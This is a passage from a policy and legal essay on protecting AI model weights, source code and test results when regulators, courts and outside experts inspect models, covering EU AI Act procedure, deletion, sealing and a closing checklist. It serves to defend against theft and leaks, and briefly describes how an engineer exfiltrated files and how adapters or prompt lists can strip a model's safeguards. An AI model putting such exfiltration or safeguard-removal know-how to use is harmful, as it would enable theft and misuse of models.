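None of these breaches exposed model weights, but they show that capable attackers target regulators, courts and law firms, and sometimes succeed. The breaches don't establish that these bodies are easier to break into than AI developers, because nobody has comparable figures for the two groups. Public bodies also have to disclose many incidents that a private company could keep quiet.

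### What the Commission has said about its plans

After OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026, Politico asked at a press briefing whether the Commission was preparing safeguards, since access to such a model could become a security risk. The spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said only that the Commission would take precautions where needed, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. He also said that nobody had yet decided who would get access. The candidates were the AI Office, the Commission department it belongs to, and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

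The Commission could have named the kind of attacker it would prepare for without helping anyone break in. RAND's security levels and the code's list of controls are both public, and neither makes it easier to steal from developers. There are fair reasons to keep the details of a defence secret, though, and in May the Commission had no model to protect yet.

The July regulation left the question open. The secure test environments that the Commission was reportedly building in the autumn don't yet have a published standard. The Commission could decide case by case, stating in each access decision the security level that officials and experts must meet.

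### Whether developers are in a position to complain

Developers have had breaches too. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and copied details from employees' discussions of its technology, but hadn't reached the systems where the company builds its models. Also in 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. They said he avoided detection at first by pasting the material into a notes app on his work laptop, saving the notes as PDFs and uploading those to a personal account.

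The poisoned version of Trivy infected about 1,000 cloud environments, according to a press report cited by CERT-EU. The Commission's mistake was therefore a common one, and an AI developer could easily have made it too.

These cases weaken any claim that weights are safe only with developers, but they don't justify lower standards for inspectors. A second copy gives a thief another chance to steal the weights, however well or badly the developer protects the first. Gekker and colleagues also note that AI companies face state threats that no company can handle alone. If a company with a large security team can't handle those threats alone, a university expert can't either.

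A stronger reply is that most inspectors never need a copy of the weights. If the weights stay on the developer's machines and little data can leave, the inspectors' own security matters much less, because anyone who steals an inspector's login can do only what the inspector could. This reply fails if the inspector demands a copy, and it doesn't cover source code or training methods.

Developers may also use security as a pretext to avoid scrutiny. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 already favours secrecy, because authorities may request only what is "strictly necessary" and the Act doesn't define the phrase. If inspectors also had to match the developer's security in every respect, a developer could refuse almost any inspector, and could raise the standard by improving its own defences just before an inspection.

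A regulator or judge can test a developer's security objection by asking what the developer requires of its own contractors, cloud suppliers and customers with special access. If contractors work on the weights from company laptops and the developer won't lend an inspector one, security is probably not the real concern. A developer with a sincere objection should also offer an alternative that still lets the inspector answer the question, such as access in a secure room instead of a copy of the weights.

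### Matching security to what the inspector holds

Holding inspectors to the developer's security standard is the right aim when they hold the same material as the developer. Suppose a developer's copy of the weights has a 1% chance per year of being stolen, while a copy in an inspector's office has a 10% chance. Keeping the second copy for four weeks adds about 0.8 percentage points, which nearly doubles the yearly risk of theft. If the office were as secure as the developer, the same four weeks would add less than 0.1 points. These figures assume the risk is spread evenly over the year. The real difference could be larger, because a spy who learns the inspection dates can prepare for them.

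An inspector with a copy of the model weights should meet the developer's full security standard, including guards, vetting and round-the-clock monitoring, and someone independent should confirm this before the copy arrives. Few regulators, law firms or experts could meet that standard quickly, which is a good reason to avoid copies. A regulator that insists on one should accept the expense of securing it.

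The standard can be lower for an expert who uses an account on the developer's system. The developer can supply a locked-down laptop and a physical security key, and close the account when the work ends. A neutral party can do this instead if the expert fears being watched. A thief would then gain little by attacking the expert's home computer. An account that gives access to a model without safeguards needs stricter protection than one that returns only a few scores.

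Source code, training methods and descriptions of a developer's defences need nearly the same protection as weights, so inspectors should read them at a secure site and take away only the notes they need. Inspectors can keep ordinary test results on a well-managed office system, unless the results contain dangerous instructions or explain how to get past a model's safeguards.

Requiring every expert to match a leading developer's security would also make inspections less independent. University researchers and small non-profits would drop out first, and the large consulting firms that remained would often have contracts with the companies they inspect. The EU's rules could avoid this, because an expert may qualify by having their own security protocols or "access to" them. The Commission could run one well-protected facility and require its experts to work there. The outside check would then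 have to cover one site instead of dozens of laptops. Courts could share such a facility too, which would be cheaper than asking the law firms in each case to build secure rooms they will use once.

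## Files, copies and deletion after the inspection

A shared facility would also make an inspection easier to close, because everything the inspectors made would be in one place. Without one, an official may have test results on a laptop, a law firm may have an expert report, and a vendor may still be backing up a server that holds a modified version of the model.

### What each leftover can expose

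| What remains | Risk to the weights | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A copy, checkpoint or fully fine-tuned version | It is a whole model | A version without safeguards, if the inspectors removed them |
| An adapter (a small add-on from fine-tuning) | None on its own | A ready-made way to remove the safeguards from a stolen copy |
| Activations or gradients in bulk | Could reveal parts of the model | The conversations that produced them |
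| Backups, disk snapshots and crash files | Can contain the whole model | Anything else on the machine |
| Test programs and short results | Almost none | Prompts that get past the safeguards |
| Notes, expert reports and exhibits | None, unless someone attached raw data | Training methods and weaknesses |

An adapter does not change the original weights and is much smaller than a fully fine-tuned version of the model. For a table of 16,384 by 16,384 weights, it might consist of two strips of 16 by 16,384, which together hold about 0.2% as many numbers as the table. It does nothing without the original model, but it would save some work for a thief who had the original.

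Accidental copies are harder to find. When a program crashes, the operating system may save the program's memory to disk, including any weights loaded there. A nightly backup can then copy the crash file to another building.

Small sets of activations are mainly a privacy problem. The 330 MB of activations that inspectors recorded to test whether a model recognises children wouldn't reveal the weights, but a thief might use them to recover some of what users wrote. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University reconstructed 92% of short texts exactly from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text.

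A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards is dangerous even without the weights, because anyone who has it can use the prompts on the public product until the developer fixes the weakness.

### Who can read the Commission's file

Much of this material may end up in the European Commission's file. Under Article 8 of the regulation the Commission adopted in July 2026, a developer can ask to see that file only after it has received preliminary findings against it. If the Commission drops a case before issuing such findings, no rival sees the file.

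The developer receives the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read everything without redactions, as long as the Commission knows their names in advance and they accept its terms. They may use what they read only in that case or in related proceedings under the AI Act. Neither the developer nor these advisers can see the Commission's internal documents, which would probably include its officials' working notes.

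Under the regulation, an adviser who joins the accused developer or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years afterwards must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the documents. They may still take the job. The Commission's own experts have no such duty to report, though they may have seen far more of a model.

Under Article 9, the Commission must tell companies whose documents are in the file that others may get access to them. It can require the companies to mark their secrets, justify each claim, supply a redacted version and describe every redaction. If a company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A company that volunteers documents for the proceedings counts as agreeing to this access, so a developer should redact documents before volunteering them.

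CCIA Europe objected to most of this in the draft. It wanted outsiders to see only what they needed to know, and warned that preliminary findings might cite source code. The final text keeps unredacted access as the default.

### Another developer's secrets in the file

Suppose the Commission accuses developer A of not testing its model thoroughly enough. The Commission's findings cite a 40-page memo in which developer B describes better tests. Six pages explain how B trains its models, and B has marked them as secret and given its reasons.

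A's managers receive the memo without those six pages. A's two outside lawyers and one technical expert read all 40 pages, but are not allowed to tell their client what the six contain. Elsewhere in the file, the expert finds a table of B's test results and thinks it undermines the Commission's case. The expert has one week from receiving access to ask for a redacted version that A's engineers can study. The Commission should grant the request only if A can't defend itself properly without that version. If the request is well founded, the Commission asks B to agree, and if B refuses, the Commission sets the terms itself.

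The Commission might also decide that one of the six pages isn't secret, or that an overriding interest justifies disclosing it. It would then tell B that it will disclose the page unless B objects within a week. If B objects, the Commission can still order disclosure, but it must give B at least another week's notice. During that time, B could ask the EU's General Court to suspend the order.

B could therefore have little more than two weeks to protect a training method that puts it months ahead. CCIA Europe asked for extensions when many documents are in dispute. The Commission can extend deadlines it sets itself, but the regulation sets this one, so B shouldn't count on more time.

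If the Commission had also tested B's model on a copy of its weights, it should put only the weights' hash and the test results in the file, never the copy itself. Article 8 gives A's outside advisers access to "all documents" in the file, and the regulation doesn't exclude weights, though they are an unusual kind of document. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, where the likely harm from disclosure outweighs the document's value to the defence. It would have a strong case for withholding weights, but keeping them out of the file would be safer.

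### How documents travel

Article 14 requires digital transmission in both directions unless exceptional circumstances make it "impossible or exceedingly difficult". In that case, the sender may use registered mail or, failing that, deliver by hand. A weight file's size alone wouldn't justify this, and the article has no exception for files too dangerous to send. A developer that wants to avoid transmitting its weights has to settle that in the access decision, before anyone asks for the file.

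The Commission also decides how and for how long it receives live data through an API. CCIA Europe complained that the draft gave developers no chance to suggest a secure method. Under the final version, the Commission "may invite" proposals but does not have to.

A file that contains malware counts as not received. This rule is sensible, but it could cause trouble in a case about AI agents that break into computers, because complete records of the agents' actions may include malicious code they wrote. The Commission must tell the sender about the problem and allow a reasonable time to fix it. Before sending such records, a developer should warn the Commission and agree with it on an isolated system to receive them.

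### When the Commission has to delete

Under Article 78(2) of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, authorities must delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for. The article doesn't set a deadline or require authorities to tell the developer that they have deleted the data.

The Commission can easily argue that it still needs its evidence. It has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation, such as a request for access, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in the EU courts. For an infringement that ended in January 2027, the Commission could keep evidence until January 2037 or later. It can also reopen a closed case, for instance if the developer gave it misleading information or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

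Test results may matter for a decade, but a copy of the weights matters only while someone might have to repeat the tests, and the developer can usually keep the disputed version until then. If the Commission doesn't trust the developer to keep it, a neutral custodian can store an encrypted copy while the Commission holds the key. Neither could then use the weights without the other, and destroying every copy of the key would make the stored file unreadable.

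CCIA Europe wanted "strict deletion requirements" at the end of an expert's contract. The final text has no separate deletion rule for experts, but it applies Article 78(2) to them, including the duty to delete. This partly meets CCIA Europe's request, since an expert whose work is finished will rarely have a reason to keep anything. Experts must also keep sensitive information available to the Commission, so they should hand over the results before deleting their own copies. The Commission could require a deletion deadline and a check on deletion in each expert's contract, which would give CCIA Europe most of what it wanted.

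### Passing information on

A national authority investigating a high-risk AI system may need information about the model inside it. Under Article 75, as it stood in March 2026, an authority that can't get this information itself can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days of the request. The relevance condition should keep weights out of most replies, because documents and test results will usually be enough. Article 78 requires the recipient to protect what it receives and to delete it, but each transfer still creates another copy in another office.

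Article 78 lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only where a confidentiality arrangement with their country guarantees adequate protection. ECO reports that in November 2026 Commissioner Virkkunen said several American states were also investigating the incidents involving AI agents. If one of them wanted the Commission's evidence, such an arrangement would have to be in place. Even then, the article would require the recipient to keep the evidence confidential but not to meet a particular level of security.

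Journalists and researchers can request documents under the EU's general law on public access. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, which explains the purpose of the confidentiality rules, lists trade secrets and public security among the interests that authorities should protect. Refusing to publish weights would be easy to defend on either ground, but refusing to publish a finding that a popular model is unsafe would be much harder to defend.

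### Sealing and appeals

US courts presume that the public may read what parties file. A judge can seal a document, which keeps it out of the public record, but the parties can't do this by agreement alone. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's template, *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, a judge must approve sealing for each specific item, and the party asking must show that it is a trade secret or otherwise entitled to protection.

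Outsiders such as newspapers can ask a judge to unseal a document, sometimes years later. In *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006), the Ninth Circuit required "compelling reasons" to seal papers attached to a motion that could decide the case. It extended that test in 2016 to any motion more than tangentially related to the merits. A trade secret can be a compelling reason, but embarrassment isn't.

Suppose an expert finds that a chatbot recognised a child and still gave dangerous advice. The public has a strong claim to see that finding, but the prompts that produced the advice might help someone misuse the model. The expert should put the prompts in a separate annex, so that the judge can seal the annex and leave the report open. Sealing doesn't keep out intruders, as the breaches of the federal filing system showed, so the expert should leave bulk data out of even a sealed annex.

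For trial, the template leaves the use of protected material to a separate order, and it stops protecting anything that lawfully becomes part of the public record there. After an appeal, a second court may also have the sealed material in its records.

### What a certificate of destruction proves

Under the template, the receiving side must return or destroy protected material within 60 days of the case's final disposition, which comes only after all appeals end. If an expert inspects a model in the first year of a lawsuit and the last appeal ends in the sixth, the expert can keep the material for about five years.

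The receiving side must then certify in writing what it has returned or destroyed and that it has kept no copies. But its lawyers may keep an archive of court papers, exhibits, expert reports, and "consultant and expert work product", even where these contain protected material. An expert's fine-tuned model or recorded activations could plausibly count as work product, so an order for a model inspection should explicitly exclude both from the archive. Someone in another lawsuit can also subpoena the archive while it exists. The lawyers must then warn the developer, which has to go to court at its own expense to stop the disclosure.

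A certificate of destruction works reasonably well for numbered paper copies, because a missing page leaves a gap. Copying a digital file leaves no such gap, so a person can destroy one copy, truthfully certify that they did, and still have another. Even an honest lawyer may not know that the firm's backup service saved the file overnight.

Deletion is also unreliable, because deleting a file normally removes only the entry that records where it is. Solid-state drives make this worse, because they move data around and have spare memory that ordinary programs can't reach. A 4 TB drive with 7% spare has about 280 GB of this memory, which is more than a compressed weight file might need. Encrypting the drive from the beginning largely solves the problem, since destroying the key makes every leftover fragment unreadable. Encryption doesn't help with backups that someone made while the drive was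 unlocked.

The certificate makes a particular person answerable for a false statement, but evidence that no copy left the building has to come from the inspection, mainly from the log of outgoing data.

### When deletion would destroy evidence

Anyone who is in a lawsuit, or can reasonably expect one, must preserve relevant evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI said it had to keep them until that September. An inspector who wipes a machine on schedule could destroy evidence that other plaintiffs need, or that the developer needs to show who caused a leak.

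The party that wants to delete evidence should give the other side notice, perhaps ten working days. If someone objects, the evidence moves to the developer's site or to a neutral custodian, under a judge's order or the Commission's decision. It doesn't have to stay on the inspector's machine in the meantime, because the duty to keep evidence doesn't require keeping it in the same place.

### A closing checklist

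The time limits below are examples. The technician is the neutral one who watched over the inspection.

1. **Access.** On the last day, the developer closes every inspector's account and collects badges, security keys and loaned laptops. It also cancels the passwords that the inspectors' programs used, which can keep working after a person's account has closed. The technician tries the old logins.
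2. **Results.** Within two days, the inspectors move the approved results to agreed storage and the technician records their hashes. Both sides state in writing whether any lawsuit or investigation requires them to preserve something else.
3. **Copies.** The technician lists every copy of the weights, including fine-tuned versions, the copy used for reruns, snapshots and backups. If the inspection created five copies, the list must show what happened to all five.
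4. **Machines.** Once the notice period has passed, the technician destroys the encryption keys, overwrites the drives and reads them from end to end to check. At 1 GB per second, a 10 TB drive takes under three hours. The technician physically destroys any drive that held unencrypted weights.
5. **Logs.** The developer immediately gets any security records that someone else kept while its own logs were off. The inspectors release their prompts when the findings are final, except for those they need for a later test, which stay encrypted with the custodian.
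6. **Certificate.** The people who did the deletion sign it, not only a lawyer. It lists each copy, how they destroyed it, and everything that anyone is still allowed to keep.
7. **Later breaches.** Anyone who still holds material reports a suspected breach to the developer's security team and to the Commission or the judge within 24 hours. The developer tells any other company whose secrets were in the same place. The duty lasts as long as the material does, and the contact list names posts instead of people, who may have left by then.

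The EU's code gives developers five days to make a first report to the AI Office about a serious breach, including theft of weights. An inspector whose files are stolen would need to warn the developer sooner than that. If the files contain login details or prompts that defeat the safeguards, the developer can cancel the logins and block the prompts, but only if it hears about the theft before the thief uses them.
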